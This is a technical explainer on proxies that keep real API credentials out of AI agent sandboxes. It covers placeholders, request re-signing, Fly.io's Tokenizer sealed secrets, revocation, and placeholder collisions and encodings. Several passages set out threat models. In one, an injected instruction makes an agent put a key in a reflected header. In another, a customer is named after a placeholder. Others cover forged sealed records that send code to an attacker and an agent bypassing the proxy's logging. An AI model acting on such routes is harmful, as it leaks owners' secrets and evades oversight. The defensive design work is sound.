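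Encryption also makes rotation harder. A surrogate in a table stays the same when the GitHub token is replaced, but with encryption the agent must receive a new surrogate, because the old one still decrypts to the revoked token.

Format-preserving encryption also gives the proxy no way to identify valid surrogates, because every string of the right shape decrypts to some other string of that shape. If a program sent a mistyped surrogate, the proxy would decrypt it to a false token without detecting the error, and GitHub would reject the token. With a table lookup, the proxy would find no entry, so it could fail closed and report the actual fault. The proxy could combine encryption with a table of valid surrogates, but the company would then lose the main advantage of encryption.

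### When the client computes with the secret

Giving a placeholder the correct shape doesn't help with services that expect a signature instead of the secret itself. HMAC, a common signing method, combines a secret with a message to produce a short code. The service also has the secret, so it repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match.

Let $s$ be the real secret, $p$ the placeholder and $M$ the message. The client computes $\mathrm{HMAC}(p,M)$, but the service expects $\mathrm{HMAC}(s,M)$. The proxy can't replace $p$ with $s$, because the request contains only the signature and not $p$ itself, and it can't convert one signature into the other. It must implement the service's signing rules and compute a new signature from $s$.

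Varlock lets developers describe those rules. For the cryptocurrency exchange in its example, the message consists of the timestamp, the HTTP method, the path with its parameters, and the request body. The proxy makes any ordinary substitutions before it signs the request, because the service will check the signature against what it receives. The proxy then overwrites the client's signature and timestamp.

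The exchange also requires an API key identifier, which is sent in the request and can have an ordinary placeholder. The signing secret can't have one, and Varlock blocks any request that contains the secret's placeholder, since a working client has no reason to send it.

Signing removes one risk of substitution. The proxy never sends an HMAC secret to the service in a request, so an error page that repeats the request can't return the secret to the agent. This gain is smaller than Varlock suggests when it describes signing as a stronger boundary than substitution, because with either method the agent lacks the real secret but can still use it through the proxy.

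AWS uses a more elaborate signature called SigV4, which covers parts of the request and can include a hash, or short fingerprint, of the body. NVIDIA explains that OpenShell removes the client's placeholder signature and signs the request again with the real keys. The proxy must collect the whole body before hashing it, and OpenShell limits this to 10 MiB. Larger uploads can use a mode that signs only the headers and passes the body through without collecting it.

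Some AWS clients divide an upload into chunks and sign each one. OpenShell can't reproduce those separate signatures, so NVIDIA recommends the headers-only mode for these clients too. The developer must also name the AWS service, and sometimes the region, in OpenShell's policy. Varlock's AWS plugin reads both from the client's original signature, which still contains them even though its cryptographic part is wrong.

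Placeholders also fail when a program in the sandbox needs a secret to verify incoming messages. Slack, for example, can sign the events it sends to an app, and the app checks them with a signing secret. A program that holds a placeholder would compute the wrong code and reject a genuine event, and replacing strings in outgoing requests does not prevent this. For such cases, laitingsheng's proposals offered passthrough, which gives the program the real value, and Varlock has a setting that does the same. The company could instead keep the secret outside the sandbox by having a trusted program there check the signature and forward only valid events to the agent.

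With a similar arrangement, an agent doesn't need a fake private key for some Google services. A Google service account normally signs a JWT with a private key, then exchanges the JWT for an access token. NVIDIA's gateway can do both steps and store the token as an ordinary credential, so the agent needs a placeholder only for the token.

### The costs of resemblance

A proxy with built-in placeholder formats needs an update when a service changes its tokens or a client adds a stricter test. For example, GitHub's classic tokens had 40 hexadecimal characters before the 2021 change, so a placeholder in the old format would fail a client that expected `ghp_`. Varlock's type declarations and Docker's template leave format updates to the developer. OpenShell's aliases avoid most of this work by matching only the prefix.

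People and software may also mistake a surrogate for a real key. An engineer who finds a realistic surrogate for a Stripe key in a log might revoke the real key or investigate a leak that never happened. Secret scanners can raise the same false alarm. OpenClaw's *Secret Placeholder Conventions* advises documentation writers to avoid prefixes such as `sk-`, `xoxb-` and `AKIA`, and to prefer plain descriptions such as `example-openai-key-not-real`. This works in documentation, where no client checks the value, but Slack's library would reject such a placeholder, as it rejected OpenShell's reference.

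Safety checks inside a sandbox can also conflict with surrogates. According to NVIDIA, the programs that start Deep Agents Code, another agent that NemoClaw supports, reject environment values shaped like credentials. The rule is meant to keep real keys out, but a surrogate that looks enough like a real key would probably trigger it too, and the agent wouldn't start.

A surrogate can also make the company's own scripts do the wrong thing. Varlock's example placeholder has the prefix of Stripe's test keys, which is fine for a library that accepts both test and live keys. But if the proxy swaps in a live key, a script that checks for `sk_test_` before it creates practice charges will charge real customers. The surrogate for a live key should therefore begin with `sk_live_`, even though it will look more alarming in a log. An attacker can also guess the row of zeros in Varlock's placeholder.

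A placeholder is therefore usually safest when it resembles a real key only as much as the client requires, as long as its prefix doesn't misstate what the key can do. If a library checks only for `xoxb-`, the placeholder can be `xoxb-placeholder-` followed by a random handle. The library will start, and an engineer who finds the string in a log can see that it isn't a real Slack token.

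## Sealed secrets that only the proxy can open

A sealed secret contains the real token in encrypted form, so the proxy doesn't need a table to look it up. A Slack placeholder such as `xoxb-placeholder-` plus a random handle works only while the proxy keeps a table that links it to the real token.

Fly.io, a company that rents out servers, built a proxy of this kind called Tokenizer, originally for an ordinary web application. *Tokenized Tokens*, the company's July 2023 essay, explains that the application needed tokens for customers' accounts at other companies, but Fly.io's engineers trusted it less than any other part of their platform. A vault would have only partly solved the problem, because most services expect the caller to send the token itself. The application would have had to read the token from the vault, and an attacker who took over the application could have done the same.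 Writing a small trusted program for each service would have been safer but tedious. Tokenizer is a single program that does that job for nearly all services.

### How sealing works

Ordinary encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock data. Public-key encryption uses a public key that only locks, which anyone may have, and a private key that unlocks, which the recipient keeps. GitHub relies on this when developers store secrets there, and its *About encrypting secrets* tells them to fetch a public key and encrypt the value before they send it.

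Tokenizer's key pair uses Curve25519, a mathematical curve widely used for encryption. The private key is a whole number $b$, and the public key is the point $B = bG$, where $G$ is a starting point on the curve that everyone shares. Software can quickly compute $B$ from $b$, but nobody knows a practical way to recover $b$ from $B$.

The sample code in Fly.io's manual, *Tokenizer* (2023), puts the secret in a sealed box, a format that several encryption libraries share. The source code of Go's *Package box* (2012) shows the steps for a message $m$:

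1. The sender draws a throwaway private key $a$ and computes the matching public key, $A = aG$.
2. The sender multiplies the recipient's public key by $a$ and derives an encryption key from the result. The recipient can derive the same key from $A$, because $bA = baG = aB$.
3. The sender encrypts $m$ and adds a 16-byte tag, which stops matching if anyone changes the encrypted text.
4. The sender joins $A$, the tag and the encrypted text into one string.

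The encrypted text is as long as the message, and $A$ takes 32 bytes, so

$$\text{length of sealed box} = \text{length of } m + 32 + 16 = \text{length of } m + 48.$$

According to libsodium's *Sealed boxes*, the library erases $a$ immediately, so even the sender can't open the box again. Each sealing draws a new $a$, so if the company seals the same Stripe key twice, it gets two strings that look unrelated. A reader who knows the format can still work out the message's length by subtracting 48 bytes from the length of the box.

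### Sealing the payments agent's Stripe key

To set up Tokenizer, the company generates 32 random bytes as the private key and passes them to the program in the variable `OPEN_KEY`. Tokenizer prints the public key when it starts. The company then writes a record in JSON with three fields:

- `inject_processor` contains the Stripe key and says how to add it to the request. By default, Tokenizer writes it into the Authorization header after the word `Bearer`.
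- `bearer_auth` contains a fingerprint of a password that the caller must present. Tokenizer hashes the password it receives and compares the two, so it doesn't have to store the password.
- `allowed_hosts` lists the permitted destinations, in this case only `api.stripe.com`.

For a restricted key of 60 characters, the sizes work out as follows:

| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Stripe key | 60 |
| SHA-256 fingerprint of the password, in base64 | 44 |
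| `api.stripe.com` | 14 |
| Field names and punctuation, without spaces | 82 |
| **Record before sealing** | **200** |
| Throwaway public key | 32 |
| Integrity tag | 16 |
| **Sealed box** | **248** |

The sealed box consists of arbitrary bytes, so the company encodes it in base64 to fit it into a header. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters, so the 248 bytes become 83 groups, or 332 characters. The manual's sample code uses Ruby's `Base64.encode64`, which inserts a line break after every 60 characters. Headers can't contain line breaks, so `strict_encode64`, which adds none, is safer.

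### From the header to the injected key

When the agent wants a list of last night's failed charges, its program sends the request through Tokenizer:

1. The program uses the address `http://api.stripe.com`, without the usual `s`. Tokenizer has to change the request and, unlike OpenShell's proxy, doesn't decrypt HTTPS to do so. The manual assumes that a private network protects this part of the journey.
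2. The program puts the 332 characters in a header called `Proxy-Tokenizer` and the password in `Proxy-Authorization`.
3. Tokenizer opens the box with its private key. If anyone has changed a single character of the encrypted text, the tag doesn't match and the box won't open.
4. Tokenizer checks the password against the fingerprint and the destination against the allowed hosts.
5. Tokenizer writes the real key into the Authorization header, removes its own two headers and forwards the request to Stripe over HTTPS.

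By default, Tokenizer blocks any request without a sealed secret. A request can carry several `Proxy-Tokenizer` headers if the service needs more than one credential. For services that use HMAC signatures, the record contains the signing key and a different instruction, `inject_hmac_processor`, and Tokenizer computes the signature itself.

The host list is optional, and leaving it out is as dangerous as leaving zerobox's list empty.

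### Instructions outside the seal

A client sometimes needs to vary how Tokenizer uses a secret. It can therefore add parameters after the sealed string, where they are neither encrypted nor protected against changes. *Tokenizer*'s programming interface defines four. `dst` names the header that will receive the secret, and `fmt` gives the text around it, such as `Bearer %s`, where `%s` marks the place of the secret. `msg` supplies the text for an HMAC signature if it isn't simply the request body. `st` chooses between the two tokens of an OAuth login, the access token that authorises requests and the refresh token that obtains new access tokens. (OAuth is the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google".)

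The first two need limits. If the agent could choose any header, an injected instruction might make it put the Stripe key in a header that the service copies into its reply or log. The sealed record can fix `dst` and `fmt`, or list permitted values under `allowed_dst` and `allowed_fmt`. The agent can't extend those lists without breaking the seal.

In johnspurlock's *Deno Sandbox*, a Hacker News discussion from February 2026, a user called ptx described the same danger for placeholders: an attacker might create a customer whose name is the placeholder, and the proxy might replace that name with the secret. The user tptacek, writing as one of Tokenizer's developers, called this the main class of bug in such designs and said that their safety depends on controlling which parts of a request may receive the secret, as well as which hosts. Tokenizer has an advantage here because it writes the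 secret only into a header that the rules permit, rather than searching the request for a string to replace.

The payments agent always uses the Stripe key in the same way, so the company can seal the header name and format along with the key. The extra text, `,"dst":"Authorization","fmt":"Bearer %s"`, adds 40 bytes to the record and brings the finished string to 384 characters.

The manual describes no similar list for `msg`, so the agent can ask for a signature on any text. This is probably a small risk, because the signature goes to an allowed host, which will reject it if it doesn't match the request.

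### What the company gains

Tokenizer's only lasting data is its private key. If the server fails, the company can start another with the same `OPEN_KEY`, and every sealed secret will work again. It can also run several copies without having to synchronize a table between them. A sealed secret in a disk snapshot keeps working too, whereas an old handle from sproxy or zerobox would fail. Development Seed chose a similar method for a proxy that runs on Cloudflare Workers, a service where programs keep no memory between requests. That proxy encrypts temporary credentials into the session token that the client sends with each request.

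The payments agent has only three secrets, so maintaining a table would be little work for the company. Sealing helps more with Fly.io's application, which had to keep tokens for many customers. The application can store the sealed tokens in its ordinary database, and a thief who copies the database can't read them.

Sealing also lets a program store a secret without ever having the unsealed version. Fly.io's companion program, SSOkenizer, handles OAuth logins for an application. When Google issues a token, SSOkenizer seals it immediately and passes only the sealed version to the application. An agent could get access to a user's calendar in the same way, without the real token entering the sandbox.

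The rules are sealed together with the secret, and nobody can loosen them. An agent with the sealed Stripe key can't add a host to the list of allowed hosts, because any change breaks the seal. It can't make a new record either, because that requires the real key, which it doesn't know. Format-preserving encryption doesn't protect the rules this way.

However, the company can't change the rules in an existing sealed secret either. To remove a host or alter the password, it has to find the original Stripe key, write a new record and seal it. The old sealed secret still works under the old rules.

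### One key opens everything

Theft of Tokenizer's private key is as dangerous as theft of the key for format-preserving encryption, because the thief can open every sealed secret, including old copies. The thief can do this on another computer, where the company's host lists and passwords have no effect, and then use any secrets still valid at Stripe or GitHub.

A tool called Sealed Secrets has the same weakness. It lets teams keep encrypted secrets in their code repositories for use on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers. If someone may have stolen the private key, Weaveworks advises treating all the sealed secrets as stolen. The team must change each underlying password or token, create a new key and encrypt the new values with it. Encrypting the old values with a new key would not help, because the thief could already have read them.

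Anyone with Tokenizer's public key can also write a record with their own rules, because the recipient of a sealed box can verify that nobody has altered it but not who made it, according to libsodium's documentation. An attacker could therefore seal their own GitHub token and a password of their choice in a record, then use it for the upload attack that Docker's proxy prevents. The password and host would pass Tokenizer's checks, so it would send the company's code to the attacker's account.

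An attacker can also use a forged record to reach places through Tokenizer that they couldn't otherwise reach. The record might list no hosts, and Tokenizer forwards requests to private network addresses. Fly.io therefore advises against giving Tokenizer a public address. If a company must give it one, the manual recommends running Tokenizer in a dedicated Fly.io organisation or adding a filter on outgoing traffic. A stricter design would require the company's digital signature on every record, but then each program that seals secrets would need a signing key.

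The person who seals a secret must also have the right public key. According to *sealed secrets*, the Kubernetes tool's documentation, the sealing certificate isn't secret, but users must make sure they have the correct one. If an attacker replaced the public key in the company's setup script with their own, an engineer would seal the Stripe key so that only the attacker could open it.

### Revoking and rotating sealed secrets

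Suppose the company has sealed the same Stripe key separately for three agents and now wants to withdraw it from one. An engineer can't delete that agent's row from a table, because Tokenizer has no such table. Tokenizer will open the agent's sealed secret whenever someone presents both the sealed secret and the right password.

The company could revoke the key at Stripe, but the other two agents would lose access too. It could replace Tokenizer's private key, but that would disable every sealed secret for every service. It could also modify the proxy to keep a list of withdrawn secrets. That list would be shorter than a full table and would contain nothing confidential, but the proxy would no longer be stateless, and if a restart lost the list, the withdrawn secrets would work again.

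The company can avoid the problem by issuing each agent its own restricted Stripe key, because it can then revoke one key without disturbing the other agents. An expiry date in the record would also help, but the manual lists no field for one. Development Seed's proxy gets a similar result by sealing temporary credentials.

Routine rotation also takes more work than it does with a table. When the company replaces the Stripe key, it has to seal the new key and deliver the sealed string to every program that held the old one.

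Replacing Tokenizer's own key affects all sealed secrets at once, because the program accepts only one `OPEN_KEY`. The Kubernetes tool makes this change more gradual by creating a new key pair every 30 days by default and keeping the old private keys, so secrets from earlier months still open. Stakater's *Key Management* warns that people call this "key rotation" even though the tool neither changes the secrets nor deletes old keys. Someone who steals an old private key can therefore still open the secrets sealed for it.

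Weaveworks recommends re-encrypting each stored secret with the current key before retiring an old one. The `kubeseal --re-encrypt` command does this for one file at a time, and the team can mark the old key as compromised once every file has been re-encrypted. A company using Tokenizer could write a similar command, but it would first have to find every sealed secret. Tokenizer keeps no list of them, and they might be in databases, environment variables and disk snapshots.

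### Why ordinary libraries can't use a sealed secret

*Tokenized Tokens* argues that Tokenizer is easy to adopt because every language Fly.io uses can already send requests through a proxy. This is true of code that the company's own developers write. The manual's Ruby example needs only a proxy address and two extra headers. But a ready-made client library takes a key in the usual place, normally connects over HTTPS, and isn't written to send the `Proxy-Tokenizer` header. The developer would have to change the address, the proxy and the headers, and a command-line tool may lack settings for some of these.

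The sealed string can't take the key's usual place either if the client checks the format. The company could put `xoxb-` in front of the 332 characters to satisfy a prefix check, as long as the proxy removed it. A length check is harder to satisfy. A classic GitHub token has 40 characters, but sealing adds 48 bytes, which take up 64 characters in base64, so even an empty sealed box would be too long.

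### A dummy for the agent and a sealed secret beside it

The solution is to give the agent a placeholder and the proxy the sealed secret. timflyio's *proxypilot* demonstrates this design, with sample output from July 2025. It uses two containers (isolated environments for programs) on one virtual machine. The agent works in the first, where `GH_TOKEN`, `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` are all set to `dummy`. The second holds the sealed secrets and runs a small program called tlsproxy. Tokenizer runs elsewhere and has the private key.

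When the GitHub command-line tool looks up `api.github.com`, a line in the first container's settings directs it back to its own machine, where tlsproxy is listening. tlsproxy decrypts the HTTPS connection with a certificate from a private authority, adds the sealed GitHub token and sends the request to Tokenizer. Tokenizer opens the token and checks that the request comes from the right Fly.io application and is going to GitHub. It then writes the real token into the Authorization header.

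In the demonstration, unmodified software worked with this arrangement, including `curl`, the GitHub tool, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's Python and JavaScript libraries. One JavaScript program had `my_api_key` in its code instead of `dummy`, and its call still succeeded.

The agent's string therefore only has to be one the client accepts. For Slack, the company could use `xoxb-dummy`. The sealed string can be as long as necessary because it never passes through a client library. Someone who broke into the second container would find only sealed tokens, which work only when that application sends them through Tokenizer.

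tlsproxy doesn't read the dummy value, so it has to choose the secret by destination. Like Docker's standard method, it couldn't tell the payments company's two GitHub tokens apart. Using a different dummy value for each token would solve this, but tlsproxy would need a small table that links each value to a sealed secret.

The two containers also aren't fully separated. According to timflyio, Fly.io's platform lets every container on the machine read the application's stored secrets, including the sealed tokens. The agent could send the sealed GitHub token directly to Tokenizer, bypassing any logging or restrictions in tlsproxy, though it still couldn't read the real token. timflyio suggests tying each sealed token to a particular machine. That would prevent the token's use on other machines, but the agent on the same machine could still use it.

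### Tokenizer and agents since 2025

Fly.io first proposed sealed tokens for agents in April 2025, in *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots*. In the essay's example, an agent that sorts someone's Gmail would receive a placeholder, and a separate machine with no AI on it would swap in the real OAuth token. This would let the agent work on the mailbox without giving it, or the company behind it, lasting access to the account.

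In the Hacker News discussion of the essay, adenta wanted a way to keep the tokens from Fly.io as well. Sealing can't hide a secret from whoever runs the proxy, so a customer who wanted that would have to run Tokenizer on another company's servers. DoctorOW asked why anyone needed the scheme, since users can revoke an OAuth token. But revocation helps only after someone notices the theft, and by then the thief may have copied the whole mailbox.

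The idea attracted more attention in February 2026, when Deno released its sandbox. tptacek wrote that Deno's method was "exactly the tokenizer" and that Fly.io had borrowed the idea too. The strings differ, though, because Deno's is a random handle that contains nothing to decrypt.

That month a user asked on Fly.io's forum, in a post titled *Sprites + Tokenizer*, how to combine Tokenizer with Sprites, the company's sandboxes for agents. The user was trying to run Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a Sprite without putting any credentials there. The user saw from the Sprite's network settings that it wasn't connected to Fly.io's private network, so it couldn't reach a Tokenizer there, and the manual advises against putting one on the public internet. A second user with the same need was meanwhile giving the agent a GitHub token limited to one repository.

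Fly.io now offers a different solution for Sprites, without sealed secrets or placeholders. According to Sprites' *Connectors*, the company stores each customer's encrypted credentials in its own database. The agent sends its request without a credential to an address such as `https://api.sprites.dev/v1/gateway/github/...`, and Fly.io's gateway adds the real token. The product page, *Hook your agent up to your APIs without handing it the keys*, says that the gateway recognises the Sprite by an identity from the platform, so the agent has no password to leak.

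Connectors avoid several of Tokenizer's drawbacks. Deleting a connector ends access immediately and destroys the stored credential. An administrator can change which Sprites may use a connector, or limit it to posting Slack messages, without handling the token again. Fly.io also renews OAuth tokens automatically. Each connector has its own identifier in the address, so the agent can choose between two GitHub tokens.

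In return, the customer has to trust Fly.io's database, and a client library that hardcodes GitHub's address won't work. Fly.io deals with the second problem by installing gateway instructions for coding agents in every Sprite.

Customers who want unmodified libraries can still use placeholders. Varlock's *Fly.io* recommends running its proxy in one Sprite that holds the real secrets and sending the other Sprites' requests through it. The forum user had asked whether Tokenizer could run similarly as a Sprite.

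## Collisions and recognising a placeholder in a request

Tokenizer reads its sealed secret from a header that serves no other purpose. Most proxies must instead find a placeholder among the other text in a request and match it to exactly one secret, which is harder. A proxy can confuse the placeholder with another string (a collision) or miss it because its characters changed in transit.

Collisions take four forms. Two placeholders may be identical, one may be a prefix of another, a placeholder may match ordinary text, and a placeholder formatted like a key may match somebody's real key.

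### Two secrets with the same placeholder

Suppose the payments company has two restricted Stripe keys, one that reads charges and one that issues refunds. An engineer uses the example placeholder from Varlock's guide, `sk_test_` and a row of zeros, for both. When the agent requests last night's charges, the placeholder in the request matches both keys. A proxy that stored its secrets in a map, as agentkernel does, would keep only the key it loaded last. One that worked through a list, as zerobox does, would always use the first. Either way, a request to read charges might carry the refund key.

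A uniqueness check prevents this. The proxy compares all its placeholders at startup and refuses to run if two are equal. Varlock promises that "every placeholder is unique per item", but it also lets an explicit value override everything else. Neither its routing guide nor *Config Item @decorators*, the reference for these settings, mentions a check for equal explicit values. The documentation therefore leaves unclear whether the promise holds when a developer writes the same value for two secrets. This is a gap in the documentation, not a reported bug. A developer can test it by giving two secrets the same placeholder and starting the proxy, or can avoid explicit values by declaring a format and letting Varlock generate the string.

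### How many random bits are enough

For random placeholders, a short calculation gives the chance of a repeat. Among $n$ placeholders there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. If each placeholder has $b$ random bits, the two members of a pair are equal with probability $1/2^b$. The chance of at least one repeat is therefore about

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^b} = \frac{n^2}{2^{b+1}}.$$

Mathematicians call this the birthday estimate, after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. It holds when the result is small.

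| Random bits | Example | Chance of a repeat among 10,000 | Number that gives a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Eight hexadecimal characters | 1.2% | 9,300 |
| 64 | keyclaw | 3 in a trillion | 600 million |
| 128 | agentkernel | $1.5\times10^{-31}$ | $2.6\times10^{18}$ |
| 256 | zerobox | $4.3\times10^{-70}$ | $4.8\times10^{37}$ |

keyclaw, a local proxy that removes secrets from text on its way to a model's provider, computes its 64 bits from a hash of the secret. The same secret always gets the same placeholder, but for different secrets the hash behaves much like a random draw.

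A collision affects the proxy only if both placeholders are in the same table, so $n$ is usually small. The payments agent, for example, has three placeholders. Even 32 bits would be enough to avoid collisions if the proxy checked each new placeholder against the table and generated another after a repeat, but resistance to guessing requires more. Engineers who trace placeholders through years of logs need them to be unique over that period, which makes $n$ much larger.

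The estimate doesn't apply to hand-written placeholders, because they aren't randomly generated. Two engineers who copy the same example get the same string, however long it is. The row of zeros in Varlock's example contains no random bits. Docker's template `sk-{rand}` avoids the problem, but a developer who leaves out `{rand}` gets the same placeholder every time.

### One placeholder at the start of another

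Suppose the company opens a second Stripe account and stores its key as `STRIPE_API_KEY_2`. In microsandbox's default format, the placeholders are `$MSB_STRIPE_API_KEY` and `$MSB_STRIPE_API_KEY_2`. A proxy that searches for the shorter one first will find it inside the longer one, replace that part with the first account's key and leave `_2` at the end. Stripe will reject the result, and an engineer may waste time checking the second account's key, which the proxy never sent.

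microsandbox's manual doesn't explain the order of its search, so this is a risk of the format and not a reported bug. In some designs the fault would come and go. agentkernel keeps its placeholders in a hash map, which has no fixed order, so the shorter string might come first in one run and second in the next. agentkernel itself is safe because all its handles have the same length, and a string can't be the beginning of a different string of equal length.

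Names vary in length, so placeholders that contain them need another rule to stop one from matching the start of a longer one. The proxy can search for the longest placeholder first, or the format can include a closing delimiter. dvergr's *Boundary secret injection*, which describes a system for running agents, uses `@@secret:BRAVE_API_KEY@@`. BoxLite, a virtual-machine sandbox, uses `<BOXLITE_SECRET:model>`. The delimiter follows the name directly, so `API_KEY@@` can't match the start of `API_KEY_2@@`.

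The delimiter works best if its characters can't occur in the name. braze-sync, a tool for the marketing platform Braze, uses placeholders such as `__BRAZESYNC.lid.offer__` but allows underscores in the last part (here `offer`). If two placeholders are adjacent, four underscores separate them. A pattern that matches as many characters as possible would include all four in the first placeholder, leaving the second without its opening delimiter. The pattern must instead stop at the nearest closing delimiter.

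OpenShell's references have no end marker, so in a URL path OpenShell reads the variable name after `openshell:resolve:env:` until it reaches a character that can't be part of one. This works for Telegram, because a slash follows the token. But if a service used paths like `/files/<token>_small`, the proxy would look for a variable called `TOKEN_small`, find none and refuse the request.

OpenShell's design notes describe splitting a header's value at spaces and looking up the part that holds the placeholder. This prevents partial matches, but it can miss a placeholder joined to other text. For example, the incident service PagerDuty expects `Token token=` with the key directly after it. OpenShell would fail to resolve that header and return HTTP 500. The failed lookup and the error are both inferred from the design notes, and neither is a reported bug.

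The proxy should also identify the whole placeholder before it checks the allowed hosts. zerobox first skips secrets that the destination may not receive, then searches for the rest. If placeholders are names, that order could defeat the longest-first rule. For example, if Stripe's host were allowed only the first account's key, the proxy would skip the longer placeholder and then find the shorter one inside it. zerobox avoids this problem because its handles all have the same length.

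### Placeholders that match ordinary text

An everyday word such as `token` makes a poor placeholder, because a plain search also finds it in unrelated headers. Starting the placeholder with a reserved marker, a string that nobody would write for another purpose, prevents this. One example is agentkernel's `AGENTKERNEL_PLACEHOLDER_`, which, according to a comment in the code, "never collides with real values".

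However, people write about placeholders, and a named reference in a manual looks exactly like a live one. Suppose the agent searches GitHub for `openshell:resolve:env:EXAMPLE` to understand an error. OpenShell's proxy would find its marker in the address, fail to resolve the name and refuse a harmless request. If the manual's example used the name of a real variable, the proxy would put that variable's secret into the search query. This case is also a deduction from OpenShell's rules. Including a random part in each placeholder removes the risk, because a manual can't contain a handle that the proxy generated after the manual was written.

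A strict format also helps prevent false matches. keyclaw accepts only `{{KEYCLAW_SECRET_` followed by up to five characters from the secret, an underscore, 16 hexadecimal digits and `}}`. Its parser ignores the example it shows to users, `{{KEYCLAW_SECRET_xxxx}}`, because it doesn't fit that pattern.

The same confusion can happen in reverse when a proxy removes real secrets from replies. If the secret is the PIN `4821` and the service reports a payment of 4821 cents, a proxy that searches for exact matches would replace the amount with a placeholder. Varlock's redaction can't distinguish a secret from ordinary text that matches it. Varlock warns about very short secrets and reports an error if a developer explicitly marks a value of one or two characters as sensitive.

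### Surrogates that match a real key

A random surrogate for a GitHub token will practically never equal a real one. There are about $2^{178}$ possible tokens with a valid checksum. Even if GitHub had issued ten billion of them, the chance that a new surrogate matched one would be about 1 in $2^{145}$.

The realistic danger is that an engineer might paste in a key from an old tutorial as the placeholder, without realising that it still works. If a request then bypassed the proxy, the service would accept the key and let the agent into the key owner's account. The proxy would also replace the key with the company's secret if a program behind it sent that key on purpose, and the request would run on the wrong account.

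The safest placeholders come from a reserved test range, a set of values that the service will never issue to anyone. Varlock's placeholder web addresses, for example, end in `invalid`. A GitHub token with a deliberately wrong checksum is also a value that will never be issued. The prefix `sk_test_` doesn't mark a reserved range, because Stripe issues working test keys that start with it. If a service has no reserved range, a long random part is the next best protection.

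### Encodings that hide a placeholder

HTTP Basic authentication hides the placeholder in base64, and the proxy can't simply search for the encoded form instead. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the result depends on where the placeholder starts:

- `abc` becomes `YWJj`.
- `xabc` becomes `eGFiYw==`.
- `xyabc` becomes `eHlhYmM=`.

The substitution code in zerobox and agentkernel doesn't decode base64, so a placeholder in a Basic header would apparently reach the service unchanged. OpenShell had the same gap until a later change added support for Basic headers and URL parameters, both of which its issue tracker had listed among the first improvements to make. Gondolin also decodes Basic headers, and it covers `Proxy-Authorization`, the header a client uses to identify itself to a proxy.

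Varlock avoids searching the request for a placeholder by having the developer select a scheme called `http-basic`. The proxy then writes the whole header from the real username and password, whatever the client sent. Varlock also removes the encoded header from replies, which a search for the plain secret would miss.

In return, a program can't select a different key by changing the placeholder in that header. Varlock also blocks any request that contains such a key's placeholder in plain text. Stripe accepts keys in either a Basic or a Bearer header, so by Varlock's description, a rule written for Basic would block requests from a library that uses Bearer.

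dvergr encodes the real username and password in advance and lets one placeholder stand for the result. The program writes `Basic ` followed by the placeholder, which a plain search can find. An ordinary client library would encode the placeholder again and hide it.

Web addresses use percent-encoding, which replaces a special character with `%` and a two-digit code. OpenShell's placeholder may therefore arrive as `openshell%3Aresolve%3Aenv%3AGITHUB_TOKEN`. Some clients encode the colons and others don't, so the proxy has to recognise both forms. OpenShell decodes each path segment and parameter before searching, then encodes the real secret to suit its position. It also checks the decoded address for leftover markers, so that its rule against unresolved placeholders covers encoded ones too.

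JSON encoding can also change a placeholder. Go's standard JSON encoder writes `<` as `\u003c` by default, so a plain search for `<BOXLITE_SECRET:model>` would miss the placeholder in a request body encoded this way. BoxLite's troubleshooting notes list request bodies among the places where its proxy substitutes secrets.

### Dollar signs, braces and angle brackets

Programs inside the sandbox may interpret a placeholder's special characters before the request leaves. In microsandbox, for example, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` holds the placeholder `$MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN`. The command `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN"` works because the shell expands the variable only once and leaves the placeholder intact. But if the agent prints the variable and copies the result into a new command in double quotes, the shell looks for a variable called `MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN`, finds none and inserts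 nothing, so GitHub receives an empty token.

Varlock 0.6.4 fixed a related fault in which one output format put values in double quotes, so a shell could expand a `$VAR` inside them. The fix was for ordinary settings, but the same expansion would damage a placeholder.

Many template engines mark variables with double braces. If the agent puts sproxy's `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}` into a template for Jinja, a Python template engine, Jinja treats it as a variable and by default leaves the space empty. Angle brackets cause a similar problem in web pages, where a browser reads `<BOXLITE_SECRET:model>` as an unknown tag and displays nothing.

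### A safe alphabet

The standard for web addresses lists the characters that never need encoding: letters, digits, hyphens, full stops, underscores and tildes. Tildes are a poor choice in a placeholder because a shell may replace them with the path of the user's home directory. Full stops are also a poor choice because they separate parts of JWTs, file names and host names. This leaves letters, digits, hyphens and underscores.

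A placeholder should begin and end with a letter or digit. Command-line programs may read a leading hyphen as the start of an option, and Markdown turns double underscores around a word into bold type. Host names are more restrictive, because software often converts them to lower case and may reject underscores. Varlock's placeholder addresses begin with `vlk-placeholder-`, which avoids both problems because it is in lower case and has no underscores.

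OpenShell's aliases fit the safe alphabet, and so do the fixed prefixes of the random handles from zerobox, Deno, Docker, Gondolin, eryx, agentkernel and sproxy. Several other formats don't. The problems below are deduced from how the other software works, not taken from bug reports.

| Format | Unsafe characters | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| `openshell:resolve:env:NAME` | Colons | Python's aiohttp library rejects a colon in a Basic username, where Stripe expects its key |
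| `$MSB_NAME` | Dollar sign | A shell replaces the placeholder with nothing |
| `{{NAME}}` in sproxy, and keyclaw's format | Braces | A template engine treats it as a variable |
| `<BOXLITE_SECRET:name>` | Angle brackets and colon | An unquoted `<` makes a shell look for an input file |
| `@@secret:NAME@@` | At signs and colon | `curl -d` reads data that starts with `@` as a file name |

dvergr largely avoids the last problem because its agents can send requests only through its own function.

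A format can build its closing delimiter from characters in the safe alphabet. OpenClaw's placeholders start with `oc-sent-v2` and finish with the word `end`. For named references, a hyphen works well because environment variable names normally don't contain one. The two Stripe placeholders could be `ph-STRIPE_API_KEY-end` and `ph-STRIPE_API_KEY_2-end`.

### Searching in pieces and in one pass

A large upload reaches the proxy in pieces, and a placeholder may begin in one piece and end in the next. OpenClaw keeps the end of each piece and searches it together with the next piece. keyclaw checks whether a piece ends with the start of a possible placeholder. Its placeholders have at most 41 characters, so it never has to check more than the last 40 characters of a piece.

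agentkernel's code has a different weakness. If the data it searches contains any bytes that aren't valid UTF-8 text, it returns all of the data unchanged. A form that combined a token with a photograph could therefore leave the sandbox with the placeholder still in it.

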